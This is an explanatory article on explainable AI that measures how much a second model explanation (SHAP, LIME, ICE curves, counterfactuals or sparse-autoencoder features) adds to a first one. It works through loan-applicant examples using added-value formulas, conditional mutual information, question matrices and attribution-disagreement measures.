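# Measuring How Much a Second Explanation of an AI Model Adds to the First

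## What it means for one explanation to add to another

Banks, hospitals and many other organisations use machine-learning models whose calculations are too long for anyone to follow. Explanation methods are programs that turn part of those calculations into something shorter, such as a list of the facts that mattered, a change that would have altered the result, a graph, or a description of something inside the model. A second explanation does not always help, because it may repeat the first, concern something the reader has no use for, or leave the reader more confused. Developers still often show two together, on the assumption that two are better than one.

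To measure how much a second explanation of a model adds to the first, an evaluator compares what a receiver can work out about the model with both explanations and with the first alone. The receiver is the person or program that already has the first explanation. The target is the fact about the model that the explanations should reveal, such as whether it would approve a loan if the applicant earned more.

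### Four kinds of explanation for one loan applicant

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, use the example of a 32-year-old with a yearly income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her current account, whose loan application a bank's model rejects. Suppose that the model puts her probability of repaying at 0.42 and that the bank lends at 0.50 or above. (These two scores, like most figures in the sample outputs below, are made up for illustration.)

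A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to one prediction. The widely used method SHAP splits the prediction f(x₀) into one share Φ per feature plus the model's average prediction:

f(x₀) = Φ₁(x₀) + … + Φ_d(x₀) + E(f(X))

For this applicant, the output might be an average of 0.60, with −0.15 for balance, −0.05 for income and +0.02 for age, which adds up to 0.42. LIME, another common attribution method, instead fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour near the applicant and reports the linear model's weights.

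A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would change the prediction. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed the form that most later work uses: the score was p because certain variables had certain values, and if those values had been different and everything else the same, the score would have been p′. Günther and colleagues' counterfactual for the applicant is that she should raise her balance to $14,000. Several counterfactuals can be true at once, so an income of $62,000 might also have been enough.

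An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the prediction for one case changes as a single feature varies and the others stay fixed. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced these curves. Her curve for balance might rise from 0.42 at $4,000 through 0.50 at $14,000 to a peak at $22,000, then fall below 0.50 again past $35,000. Complex models can produce a drop like that, even though it would be a strange policy for a bank.

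The fourth kind concerns the model's internals, so for this one let the bank's model be a language model that reads the application as text. Inside such a model the text becomes long lists of numbers, the activations, and a single number often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that engineers train to rewrite those activations as a sum of a few learned features. Training minimises

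‖x − x′‖² + α‖h‖₁

where x stands for the activations, x′ for the rewritten copy and h for the strengths of the learned features. The first term penalises a bad copy and the second penalises the use of many features, with α setting the balance. "Feature" here means something learned inside the model, as opposed to an input such as income. *Position* (2025), a paper on what SAEs are good for, counts a feature as interpretable only if its values track the presence or absence of a single concept.

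An SAE feature description is a short text about what the feature responds to. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025) used an SAE with 16,384 features for Google's language model Gemma-2B. They had the model write the descriptions itself by strengthening one feature at a time while it completed a sentence about the meaning of a placeholder word. The description for feature 471 refers to the "credit, or financial risk associated with an entity". For the loan applicant, the output might be that feature 471 is strongly active on the words about her balance.

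### Repetition, complementarity, contradiction and irrelevance

Two explanations of the same model can stand in four relations, and it takes a target to tell them apart.

In the simplest case, the second explanation repeats the first. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing explanations visually, applied several explainers to the German Credit data, which describes 1,000 applicants by 20 attributes. All of the explainers gave savings under 100 DM a positive contribution for applicants in that category and a negative one for applicants outside it. Someone who has seen the direction of that effect in one explanation learns nothing new about it from the others.

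Two explanations are complementary when together they reveal more about the target than either does alone. The "explanation card" of Günther and colleagues is an example. A decision tree, trained on a version of the same German data, rejects an applicant without savings, and the counterfactual advice is to save 100 DM. The card adds that this advice holds for any larger sum as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, and that it may not hold if the applicant changes jobs. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative about the model, in a precise mathematical sense, if and only if it comes with a region of stability around either itself or the applicant.

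Two explanations contradict each other when they lead the receiver to incompatible answers. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME on a credit-risk model. LIME's top feature, whether the borrower owns a home, ranks eleventh under SHAP, while SHAP's top feature ranks third under LIME. The paper concludes that the methods agree on which features belong near the top but not on their order. So the two explanations contradict each other for a receiver who wants to know the most important feature, but mostly agree for one who wants a shortlist.

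Two explanations can seem to contradict each other even when both are correct. In a heart-disease example from Günther and colleagues, SHAP values for age, plotted for one patient and the 50 most similar patients, rise with age. But an ICE curve would show that the model's prediction for that patient falls when age alone increases. The SHAP plot contains only age's share of the prediction, and the shares of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, can change as age changes. A doctor needs to know this to use the two explanations together rather than choose between them.

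Irrelevance is the relation evaluators can most easily miss, because an irrelevant explanation may be accurate. Tatsat and Shater also list SAE feature 2691, whose description begins "To give, yield, or produce". This feature may well be active somewhere in the loan application, but that doesn't help an applicant who wants to know what to change.

A second explanation can add little to the first even when the two have low overlap, as the loan example shows. Here, the first explanation is the top line of the attribution, "balance lowered the score most", and the target is the model's decision on an edited copy of the form.

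| Second explanation | Input features in common with the first | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| With an income of $62,000, the model would have approved | None | Complementarity: the receiver can now predict the effect of a raise |
| Another attribution's top line: "age lowered the score most" | None | Contradiction: the receiver has two rival guides to which edit matters most |
| SAE feature 2691 is active on the form | None | Irrelevance: no prediction about any edit improves |

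All three have zero overlap, but only the income counterfactual helps. High overlap doesn't prove that one explanation repeats the other, either. The advice to reach $14,000 names the same feature as the attribution but adds an amount.

### The added-value formula

What separates the income counterfactual from the other two is its effect on the receiver's performance. Measures of added value therefore share one general form. Write E₁ for the first explanation, E₂ for the second and S for the receiver's score on questions about the target:

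added value of E₂ given E₁ = S(E₁, E₂) − S(E₁)

Suppose a loan officer looks at 20 edited copies of the form and predicts whether the model will approve each one. With no explanation she gets 10 right. She gets 13 with the attribution, 16 with the counterfactual and 17 with both. If the attribution comes first, the counterfactual adds (17 − 13)/20 = 0.20. If the counterfactual comes first, the attribution adds (17 − 16)/20 = 0.05. The total gain over no explanation is seven forms either way, 3 + 4 or 6 + 1, and the order only decides which explanation gets the credit for what both could have supplied. (With people, the order of display may change the joint score as well.)

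The asymmetry can be total. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases from the rule

Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂·1[X₃ ≥ 0] + noise

where the bracketed term equals 1 if X₃ is zero or more and 0 otherwise. The outcome therefore rises with X₂ in about half the cases and falls in the rest. They trained a model on the data and drew its partial dependence plot, the curve of the average prediction as one feature varies. It was nearly flat, as if X₂ had no effect. The ICE curves sloped clearly up or down. For someone who has seen only the average, the ICE curves add a great deal. But the average is computable from the ICE curves, so for someone who starts with those and can do the arithmetic, the partial dependence plot adds nothing.

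Changing the target also changes the result. If the loan officer has to say which feature lowered the score most, by SHAP's definition, she can answer correctly from the attribution alone. The counterfactual's added value then drops to zero, though neither explanation has changed.

How much an explanation adds depends most of all on who receives it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a theorem about an ideal decision-maker who knows how features, predictions and real outcomes are related across the population and always draws the right inference. If this agent already has a loan applicant's features and the model's prediction, no explanation can improve its expected performance, because the explanation is computed from those features and that prediction and so contains no further information about the outcome. The value for the ideal agent is therefore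 zero however good the explanation is. Explanations can still help real loan officers, because they cannot make all those inferences themselves. Any reported figure therefore needs a statement of what information the receiver already had and what they could do with it.

A second explanation can also have negative value for a person, who may be misled by it and do worse than with the first alone. This is one reason to run experiments with people. An ideal receiver's expected score never falls, because it can always ignore a useless explanation.

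### Entropy, mutual information and conditional mutual information

For an ideal receiver, information theory supplies a ready-made version of the formula. It starts from entropy, the average uncertainty about an unknown T, measured in bits:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because guessing heads is usually right.

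Mutual information is the amount by which a clue E reduces that uncertainty on average:

I(T; E) = H(T) − H(T | E)

where H(T | E) is the uncertainty that remains once the receiver has the clue. Someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and a witness reports the result. A witness who is always right provides 1 bit. One who is wrong 10% of the time provides 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, and one who was watching a different coin provides none.

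Conditional mutual information is what a second clue adds for a receiver who already has the first:

I(T; E₂ | E₁) = H(T | E₁) − H(T | E₁, E₂)

Suppose the first witness is wrong 10% of the time. If the second witness just repeats the first, the second report adds 0 bits. If the second watched the coin independently and is also wrong 10% of the time, it adds 0.21 bits, reducing the remaining uncertainty from 0.47 to 0.26 bits. The independent witnesses agree on 82% of tosses, so they look largely redundant from their reports alone. Explainers that agree, as on the German Credit data, can look redundant in the same way, but the second still adds information if their errors are independent. Explainers that probe the same model in similar ways probably share quite a few errors.

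The link with the general formula is exact when the receiver is scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the true answer. An ideal receiver's average score is then −H(T | E₁) with the first explanation and −H(T | E₁, E₂) with both. Subtracting the first score from the second gives the added value, I(T; E₂ | E₁). The mutual information between the two explanations, I(E₁; E₂), instead measures their overlap without reference to a target, so it has the same weakness as the overlap column in the table.

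### From varied explanations to measured ones

The early argument for offering several explanations was based on differences between people. In *Towards complementary explanations using Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Silva, Fernandes and colleagues argued that some people understand pictures more easily and others understand words more easily. They concluded that a model should give explanations in different styles and at different depths, as many as the decision-maker needs to feel confident. Their network gave three explanations for each medical case: a rule, a similar case, and a similar-looking case with the opposite label.

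Silva and colleagues scored each explanation for correctness (how often it held where it applied), completeness (the share of training cases it covered) and compactness (its length in bytes after compression). When the network separated excellent cosmetic results of breast-cancer treatment from all others, its rules were 99.91% correct but covered only 3.69% of cases. The similar-case explanations covered 95.20% of cases and were 85.69% correct. They scored each explanation separately, so although the strengths of the two types look complementary, the figures cannot show whether someone who had the rule would gain anything from the similar case.

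In *Learning to Explain with Complemental Examples*, Kanehira and Harada (2018) explained an image classifier's output with a pair of explanations, a short statement (such as "throat color is white" for a bird) and ten example images. Another neural network, the "reasoner", had to recover the classifier's output from the pair. It matched the classifier on 59.8% of bird images and on 73.8% of images in a task about the attractiveness of photographs. During training, they maximised interaction information, I(T; E₁ | E₂) − I(T; E₁), which measures how much more information the statement gives about the classifier's output when the examples are known.

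Interaction information is close to added value but not the same. Suppose the target is the result of two coin tosses and each explanation reveals one of them. The second explanation adds a full bit, yet the interaction information is zero, because that bit would be just as useful without the first explanation. A system trained on interaction information alone would not be rewarded for producing such a pair, though a person would want both halves. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) took readers into account by proposing that the second explanation be chosen based on the mistakes readers tend to make with the first.

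## Screening a pair by the questions each explanation can answer

An evaluator can make a first comparison on paper, before collecting any data. The procedure starts with a list of the questions that the receiver wants to answer about the model. The evaluator marks the questions that someone could answer correctly from the first explanation alone, does the same for the second, and counts those that only the second answers. If A(E) is the set of listed questions that an explanation E answers, then

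questions added by E₂ after E₁ = |A(E₁) ∪ A(E₂)| − |A(E₁)|

where the bars mean "the number of questions in". This is the added-value formula with the number of answerable questions as the score. It assumes a receiver who reads each explanation correctly and draws no conclusion that goes beyond its scope, meaning the questions that it can validly answer.

### Four questions and three explanations

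Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, wrote four questions that suit this purpose. Theirs concerned Alex, who scored 31 when he needed 50 for a higher credit limit. For the rejected loan applicant with $4,000 in her account, they become:

- **Feature ranking:** which features had the biggest impact on her score?
- **Feature effect:** did her current balance raise or lower her score?
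- **Direction of change:** if her balance rose and everything else stayed the same, would her score rise or fall?
- **Action:** what could she change to reach 0.50?

Their marks for three common explanations look like this:

| Question | Attribution | ICE curves | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ranking | Yes | No | No |
| Feature effect | Yes | No | No |
| Direction of change | No | Yes | No |
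| Action | No | Yes | Yes |

If someone already has the attribution, the ICE curves answer two more questions and the counterfactual answers one more. If they already have the ICE curves, the attribution answers two more and the counterfactual answers no new ones. By this count, someone who has the attribution should get the ICE curves next, and then doesn't need the counterfactual.

Some of the entries are "No" because a negative share in the attribution doesn't show whether the applicant should raise or lower her balance. Her balance had a share of −0.15, and she would gain from raising it. Another applicant, identical except for a balance of $40,000, would gain from lowering it. Balance could have a negative share for both, because both are at low points on the ICE curve for balance, which peaks at $22,000 and falls below 0.50 past $35,000.

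*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem is general. The proof applies to attribution methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the shares add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. If a model uses balance alone, balance's share must therefore be the prediction minus the average, whatever the model's slope at that point. Two such models might both give 0.42 at $4,000 and average 0.57, so balance's share is −0.15 in each. Yet one model's score may rise as the balance goes up from $4,000, while the other's falls. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the share that its own function would give it.

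SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline input. Bilodeau and colleagues consider every possible rule for guessing the direction of change from such an attribution. For each rule, they add its worst-case success rate on models that rise to its worst-case success rate on models that fall. A coin toss gets 50% on each, for a total of 100%, and no rule can do better for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks. They recommend running the model on many changed inputs instead, which is how an ICE curve is made.

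Some attributions do give the direction. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP share is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. A receiver who knows both values can usually work out the weight, and so the direction. A method that reports the model's slope at the applicant's values also gives the direction, at least for very small changes. The marks therefore depend on both the method and the kind of model, and the column heading "attribution" is a simplification.

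The ICE column has "No" for ranking because a steep curve doesn't imply a large share. If the applicant's income is exactly average, income gets a share of zero in a linear model, however steep its curve. All nine people whom Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi interviewed still tried to read a ranking off the curves. A counterfactual doesn't give a ranking either, because it names the changes that get the applicant over the threshold most easily. Her age may have lowered her score more than her balance did, but she can't change her age. A counterfactual also doesn't show the direction of change. Knowing that $14,000 is enough doesn't show whether $5,000 would score higher than $4,000, or $40,000 higher than $14,000.

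A doubtful entry is "Yes" only if the question has the same answer for every model that could have produced the explanation. If the evaluator can think of two models that fit the explanation but for which the answers differ, the entry is "No".

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) used a similar distinction in a study with 200 participants, separating the information an explanation conveys ("explicated") from the information it leaves open ("unspecified"). For each explanation, participants judged one statement of each kind as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". One statement, shown with a chart of feature importance for a diabetes model, was that a higher BMI and insulin level would increase the predicted risk. The right answer is "cannot infer", because the chart ranks the features without giving the direction of their effects. Participants found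 unspecified information harder to identify than explicated information for all four types of explanation in the study. Evaluators who fill in a matrix from intuition could easily fail to identify it too.

### Marks depend on definitions and on the wording of the questions

A correct "Yes" can still be ambiguous. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that attributions have meaning only relative to their assumptions. For SHAP, the most important assumption is often the value function, which determines what the model is taken to predict when only some features are known.

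Suppose the bank's model uses only income, but people with low balances also tend to have low incomes. The average score is 0.60, the applicant's income gives her 0.42, and people with her balance score 0.50 on average. One version of SHAP fills in unknown features from applicants in general. It gives income −0.18 and balance 0. Another version fills them in from applicants who share the known values. Knowing only her balance would then lower the expected score by 0.10, while learning it after her income would change nothing. SHAP averages these two changes, so balance gets −0.05 and income gets −0.13. Both versions answer the question about feature effect, but they disagree about a feature the model never uses, so the matrix should state which version it covers. Neither version should get a "Yes" in the matrix for the question of whether the model uses balance at all. In the first version,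 a nonzero share shows that the model uses the feature, but a share of zero doesn't show that it ignores the feature, since a used feature can also get zero, like the exactly average income in the linear model. In the second version, neither a zero nor a nonzero share settles the question.

The wording of the questions has at least as much influence on the count. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, published an earlier matrix with broader questions:

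| Explanation | Questions it can address |
|---|---|
| Attribution | Why? |
| Plot of how the prediction changes with a feature | What if? How to be that? How to still be this? |
| Counterfactual | Why? Why not? How to be that? |

"How to be that" is about what would produce a different prediction, and "How to still be this" is about what could change without affecting the prediction. An ICE curve fits the second row. If the first explanation is an ICE curve, adding a counterfactual answers two more questions on this list, "Why" and "Why not", but none in the four-question matrix.

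The two matrices don't really disagree about counterfactuals. "Because your balance was under $14,000" is a reasonable answer to "Why was I rejected?", but it gives neither a ranking nor a share. Quite different answers to a broad question can earn the same mark, which hides the differences between them. In the 2020 matrix, an attribution adds nothing after a counterfactual because both answer "Why", even though only the attribution contains a ranking. Narrow questions with checkable answers are less likely to hide such differences.

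Such mappings rest on expert judgement. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) bases its guide on a review of surveys of explanation methods, followed by feedback from five specialists. It notes that a product team may prefer to group the questions differently. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) recommends finding out what users ask before choosing the methods.

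The order matters because a list that starts from the available methods will have gaps. Liao, Gruen and Miller built their first list of questions partly from existing explanation methods, then interviewed 20 designers at IBM about what users of their products ask. Of the 170 user questions they collected, 46 were not covered by the list. About half of those had little to do with AI products in general, but the other 24 led to five new forms of question. The evaluator should therefore include a row for every question the receiver cares about, even if neither explanation answers it and the row has "No" in every column.

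### What the count leaves out

The counterfactual's zero after ICE curves depends on reading "action" as a change to a single feature. An ICE curve varies one feature at a time, and in a later online test Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi limited the question to a single feature. Suppose the loan applicant can save only another $5,000 and expects a raise of $5,000. Her curves show 0.46 for the higher balance and 0.45 for the higher income, and neither is enough for approval. Adding the two gains to her current 0.42 gives 0.49, which is still a rejection. But if the two changes together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate gains, the model's true score for the combination might be 0.51, enough for approval.

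She could not learn this from the curves, but a counterfactual can list both changes together. Once the evaluator splits "action" into "which single change?" and "which combination of changes?", the counterfactual answers one question that the ICE curves cannot. A plot over two features at once would also cover this case, but a model with six features needs 15 such plots to cover every pair, and those would still miss combinations of three.

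A receiver may also want to know how much each part of a joint change contributed, which none of the three explanations in the matrix can answer. In the example, the total gain is 0.09, of which 0.04 comes from changing balance alone, 0.03 from changing income alone and 0.02 from changing both together. A common method splits the 0.02 equally between the two features. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) objects that an equal split ignores whether a feature makes the interaction possible early on or benefits from it later, after other features have changed. It proposes a method that accounts for the steps between the original input and the changed one.

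Some questions need both explanations. Answering "Should she increase the feature that lowered her score most?" requires a ranking from the attribution and a direction from the ICE curves. Neither explanation is marked for this question because neither can answer it alone, so the formula leaves it out of the pair's count. The evaluator can fix this by adding a column for the pair and counting the marks in that column instead of the union of the two separate columns.

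The count also does not increase when the second explanation answers the same question as the first. A LIME ranking adds zero after a SHAP ranking, whether it confirms the SHAP ranking, exposes an error in it, or leaves the receiver with two conflicting rankings. Telling these outcomes apart requires examining the actual outputs.

Finally, the screen counts every question equally. An applicant who only wants to know what to do has one question, and after an attribution, the ICE curves and the counterfactual each answer it. The counterfactual is probably the better choice because it is one sentence long and the curves fill a page. An evaluator can weight the questions and add up the weights, as long as the weights reflect the receiver's needs and not a wish to favour one explanation.

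With these corrections, the matrix is useful for finding pairs that have no obvious purpose. If the count is zero, the second explanation needs some other justification, such as checking the first. A positive count shows only that a careful reader could learn something from the second explanation.

### The complementary-explanation framework

Xuan and colleagues' 2025 framework chooses the second explanation to correct mistakes readers make with the first. They proposed it as an alternative to two simpler remedies. One is to add a disclaimer, such as a note that an explanation applies only to this patient. But explanations leave out so much that a complete list would overwhelm the reader. The other is to let people explore a model interactively, though they may not find what they need.

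In the first step, Xuan and colleagues identify what each type of explanation conveys and what it leaves open. Their table covers ten types, in three groups that describe the whole model, single predictions or parts of the data:

| Explanation | Explicated information | Unspecified information |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence plot | A feature's overall effect on the output | Interactions between features; single cases |
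| Decision rules or trees that imitate the model | Approximate overall behaviour | How faithful the imitation is; relationships between features |
| Global feature importance | How much each feature matters overall | Importance in single cases; interactions |
| Data distribution analysis | Statistics, outliers and the spread of each feature | How the distribution affects predictions |
| Counterfactual or decision surface | Changes that would alter one prediction | How those changes affect other predictions |
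| Feature attribution | Each feature's contribution to one prediction | Interactions; global importance |
| Nearest neighbours | The training cases closest to an input | Global patterns |
| Influence function | How a data point influenced a prediction | How interactions between data and features affect predictions |
| Prototypes and criticisms | Typical cases and exceptions | Broader regional patterns; how well the model generalises |
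| Regional feature importance | What matters within one part of the data | Global importance; variation between regions |

The table is a useful prompt, but it is incomplete. Its counterfactual row does not list feature importance among the things left open, although Xuan and colleagues' main example of a misreading is that people infer importance from a counterfactual. Its attribution row similarly omits the direction of change. Someone who relied on the table alone would miss these two gaps, which are among the most important in the loan example. Listing the receiver's own questions would have revealed both.

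The second step is to choose a partner for the first explanation, using four criteria:

- **Novelty:** the second explanation should go beyond the first. An attribution does not reveal whether a patient's values are unusual, and an analysis of the data distribution does.
- **Granularity:** it can give a broader or more detailed view. Location may matter most for house prices in general, while size matters more for one particular house.
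- **Non-redundancy:** it should not repeat too much. Xuan and colleagues consider decision rules and counterfactuals largely redundant, since both concern the feature values that determine an output.
- **Coherency:** the two should share enough context for readers to connect them. A counterfactual and global feature importance fail here, because one concerns a single case and the other the whole model.

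The criteria for granularity and coherency conflict. The house-price pair combines a global view with a local one, but the same combination is the reason for rejecting the pairing of a counterfactual with global importance. One could defend the house-price pair by arguing that both explanations rank features and so are easy to compare. That rule is plausible, but the framework does not include it.

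The example of redundancy also holds only when the rules are exact and come first. A counterfactual then adds nothing, because anyone with the rules can derive every counterfactual from them. If a single counterfactual comes first, the rules add a great deal to it. If the rules only imitate the model, as in the table, a counterfactual computed on the real model provides one reliable check on them.

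Another difficulty is that novelty depends on what the reader already knows. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, describe it as highly subjective and recommend measuring it by asking people. They also list coherence and novelty among the criteria that may involve a trade-off.

Xuan and colleagues' best example is a model that predicts the risk of a heart attack. The attribution shows cholesterol as the biggest factor, so a patient may think lowering cholesterol is enough. The counterfactual suggests lower blood pressure together with more exercise. The counterfactual alone might lead the patient to believe those two factors matter most, which the attribution corrects. This pair also does well on the four-question matrix, because the attribution answers the first two questions and the counterfactual answers the last.

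### Richness, overlap and gain

The third step is to put numbers on a pair. Xuan and colleagues define three scores for explanations X and Y:

- **Information richness**, H(X), is the amount of intelligible information that X conveys about the model's behaviour.
- **Mutual information**, I(X;Y), is the amount that X and Y share. They write it as H(X) ∩ H(Y).
- **Information gain**, IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X;Y), is the amount that Y adds for someone who has X.

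The symbols come from information theory, but richness, unlike entropy, is not based on a probability distribution and has no fixed unit. Xuan and colleagues suggest estimating it from measures such as an explanation's length, number of new concepts and number of features, but they do not settle on one. The choice can determine whether a second explanation appears to add anything. For example, an attribution might cover balance, income and age, and be followed by the counterfactual "raise your balance to $14,000". Counted in features, the counterfactual has a richness of 1 and an overlap of 1, so the gain is zero. Counted in words, it has a richness of 5 and shares only "balance", so the gain is 4.

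Xuan and colleagues add that richness should grow more slowly than content, because readers struggle to process very complex explanations. This is sensible, but it means that subtracting I(X;Y) from H(Y) no longer gives the richness of the new content. Suppose richness is the square root of content. An explanation with 25 units of content, 4 of them shared, has H(Y) = 5 and I(X;Y) = 2, for a gain of 3, but the 21 new units on their own have a richness of about 4.6.

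#### Length and feature counts as measures of richness

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), one of the studies that Xuan and colleagues cite for these estimates, treats length and new concepts as sources of difficulty. Participants read sets of rules about the food preferences and medicines of imaginary aliens, then checked whether a recommendation followed from the rules. The sets had 2, 6 or 10 lines, or introduced between one and five new concepts. Participants were slower when there were more lines or more concepts. In a follow-up, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), new concepts had the largest effect on response time, followed by length. Neither result shows that a longer explanation conveys more.

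*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) also provides direct evidence against counting features. In an experiment, people looked for an explanation's concepts in an image, and the researchers used their selections to predict the model's output. Going from 8 to 32 concepts would have raised a richness score based on the number of concepts, but the share of correct predictions fell from 64.8% to 63.6%, and the share of concepts that people recognised fell from 71.7% to 56.8%.

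Longer explanations can even do harm. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of language models' explanations for their answers and found that longer ones made people more confident that the answers were correct, even where the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. A score that rewards length would also reward this effect.

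#### Irrelevant text counts as gain

Even if H were redefined as a proper entropy, a second problem would remain because none of the three scores refers to a target. If H(Y) = 5 bits and I(X;Y) = 2 bits, the gain is 3 bits. Appending 5 bits of random noise to Y raises H(Y) to 10 bits and leaves the overlap at 2. The gain rises to 8 bits, though the receiver has learned nothing more about the model.

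Information theory shows where the extra 5 bits go. With proper entropies, H(Y) − I(X;Y) equals H(Y | X), the part of Y that nobody could have predicted from X. For any target T, it splits in two:

H(Y | X) = I(T; Y | X) + H(Y | X, T)

The first term on the right is the added value for an ideal receiver, measured in bits. The second is the information in Y that is new but irrelevant to the target. If 2 of the 3 bits in the original gain were useful, then only 2 of the 8 bits in the padded gain are useful. A repaired information gain would therefore be an upper bound on added value, and often a loose one.

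Length and concept counts do not exclude random noise, although Xuan and colleagues could reply that richness does, because it covers only intelligible information about the model. But richness would still include irrelevant information that is intelligible and about the model, like the accurate description of an SAE feature that was no use to the loan applicant. Excluding such information requires a target, so the measures that compare predictions of the model start by fixing one.

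A fixed list of questions already helps. *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021) proposes an automated relative of the question matrix, the Degree of Explainability (DoX). It takes a list of topics and a list of general questions, such as why, how and when. Software breaks a text into clauses, finds those that concern each topic, and uses a language model to estimate how pertinent they are to each question. With P(q, a) as the total pertinence for question q about topic a,

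average DoX = Σ P(q, a) / (number of questions × number of topics)

When scored against a list of topics about heart disease, a sentence about having an article accepted by a journal gets zero. One saying that angina occurs when part of the heart gets too little oxygen averages 0.29, with 0.57 for "why" and zero for "who" and "when". An evaluator could score the first explanation alone, then both together, and take the difference, which would be zero if the second explanation were about something else.

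DoX assumes that the text is correct and measures only whether it is pertinent. "Balance matters most for every applicant" would probably score well as an answer to "why", but nobody could infer it from one applicant's attribution. The hand-made matrix takes longer to build, but building it includes checking whether each answer is valid. Like the plain count, average DoX gives every question the same weight. The paper acknowledges that some questions may matter more to people, but says that any choice of weights is somewhat subjective.

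#### Overlap as both a fault and a requirement

Xuan and colleagues want the overlap between two explanations to be low but not zero. If it is too high, the second explanation takes effort to read but adds little. If it is close to zero, readers may struggle to reconcile the two and form one understanding of the model. They also think shared information reduces the mental effort of combining the explanations.

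Both concerns are reasonable, but a single number cannot represent them. For a given H(Y), information gain is highest when the overlap is zero, an outcome Xuan and colleagues call suboptimal. Suppose three candidates for a second explanation each have a richness of 5, with overlaps of 0, 2 and 4.5. Their gains are 5, 3 and 0.5. Under the framework, something like the middle one is preferable, but there is no threshold that would explain why an overlap of 2 is better than 1 or 3. An evaluator who ranks the candidates by gain will choose the first, which is the suboptimal case.

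The examples suggest that "shared information" can mean either that two explanations are about the same things or that they give the same answers. According to Xuan and colleagues, an attribution and a counterfactual fit together because they have the same scope, context and features. Two explanations are redundant, however, when they give the same answers. In the four-question matrix, the attribution and the counterfactual concern the same applicant and the same features, but they answer none of the same questions.

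An evaluator can record redundancy and coherence separately. For redundancy, the matrix already gives the number of shared answers. For coherence, the evaluator can note whether both explanations concern the same case, features and output. Recording them separately removes the contradiction, but it doesn't settle how much common subject matter readers need.

Only experiments with readers can settle that, and the 2025 paper contains none. Xuan and colleagues left user studies to future work, in particular a test of whether complementary explanations reduce misconceptions more than a plain statement of each explanation's limits. They also planned to examine trust and mental effort, and they expected that different groups might disagree about which explanations complement each other. Two of the four researchers, Xuan and Sokol, later ran user studies for *Explanation Navigator*.

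## Detecting repetition by comparing explanation outputs

The question matrix gives SHAP and LIME rankings the same marks, so it cannot show whether the two rankings match for a particular applicant. An evaluator has to run both methods and compare their outputs. This takes little effort because it needs no participants and standard formulas exist. The result is harder to interpret, because the overlap between two explanations does not measure how much the second one adds.

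### Measures for two attributions of one prediction

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) developed six measures of disagreement between explanations in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, after interviewing 25 data scientists who regularly explain models. Almost all of them (22) almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. For 21, the set of top features mattered most. Many also looked at the features' signs (19), their order (18), and the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score (16). But 24 said that raw values are not comparable across methods, since LIME's are the weights of a linear model and SHAP's are shares of a prediction, so the measures use only ranks and signs.

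Suppose a bank has a larger credit model with 20 features, and SHAP and LIME both explain one rejection. These are the top five features by absolute size, with the sign of each share or weight:

| Rank | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loan length (−) | Loan length (+) |
| 2 | Savings (−) | Years in current job (+) |
| 3 | Age (+) | Monthly payment (−) |
| 4 | Loan amount (−) | Savings (−) |
| 5 | Checking balance (−) | Housing (+) |

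The lists share two features, loan length and savings. In the formulas below, k is the length of each list and m is the number of shared features.

| Measure | Formula | Value here | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | m / k | 2/5 = 0.40 | Order and signs |
| Rank agreement | shared features at the same rank / k | 1/5 = 0.20 | Signs, and near misses in rank |
| Sign agreement | shared features with the same sign / k | 1/5 = 0.20 | Order |
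| Signed rank agreement | shared features with the same rank and sign / k | 0/5 = 0 | Near misses in rank |
| Jaccard index | m / (2k − m) | 2/8 = 0.25 | Order and signs |
| Rank correlation | 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) | 0.80 | Signs, and whether a swap is near the top or the bottom |
| Pairwise rank agreement | pairs of features in the same order / all pairs | 5/6 = 0.83 | Signs, and how far apart the features are |

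For the last two measures, the evaluator chooses n features of interest and ranks them within that set, and d is the difference between a feature's SHAP and LIME ranks. The values here are for loan length, savings, age and housing. SHAP ranks them in that order and LIME swaps the last two, so Σd² = 2.

The Jaccard index is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. When the lists are equally long, it is feature agreement F on another scale, F / (2 − F), so a feature agreement of 0.40 and a Jaccard index of 0.25 are the same result. The index predates the six measures of Krishna and colleagues and is not one of them. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) lists it as one of the two most widely accepted ways to compare sets of features.

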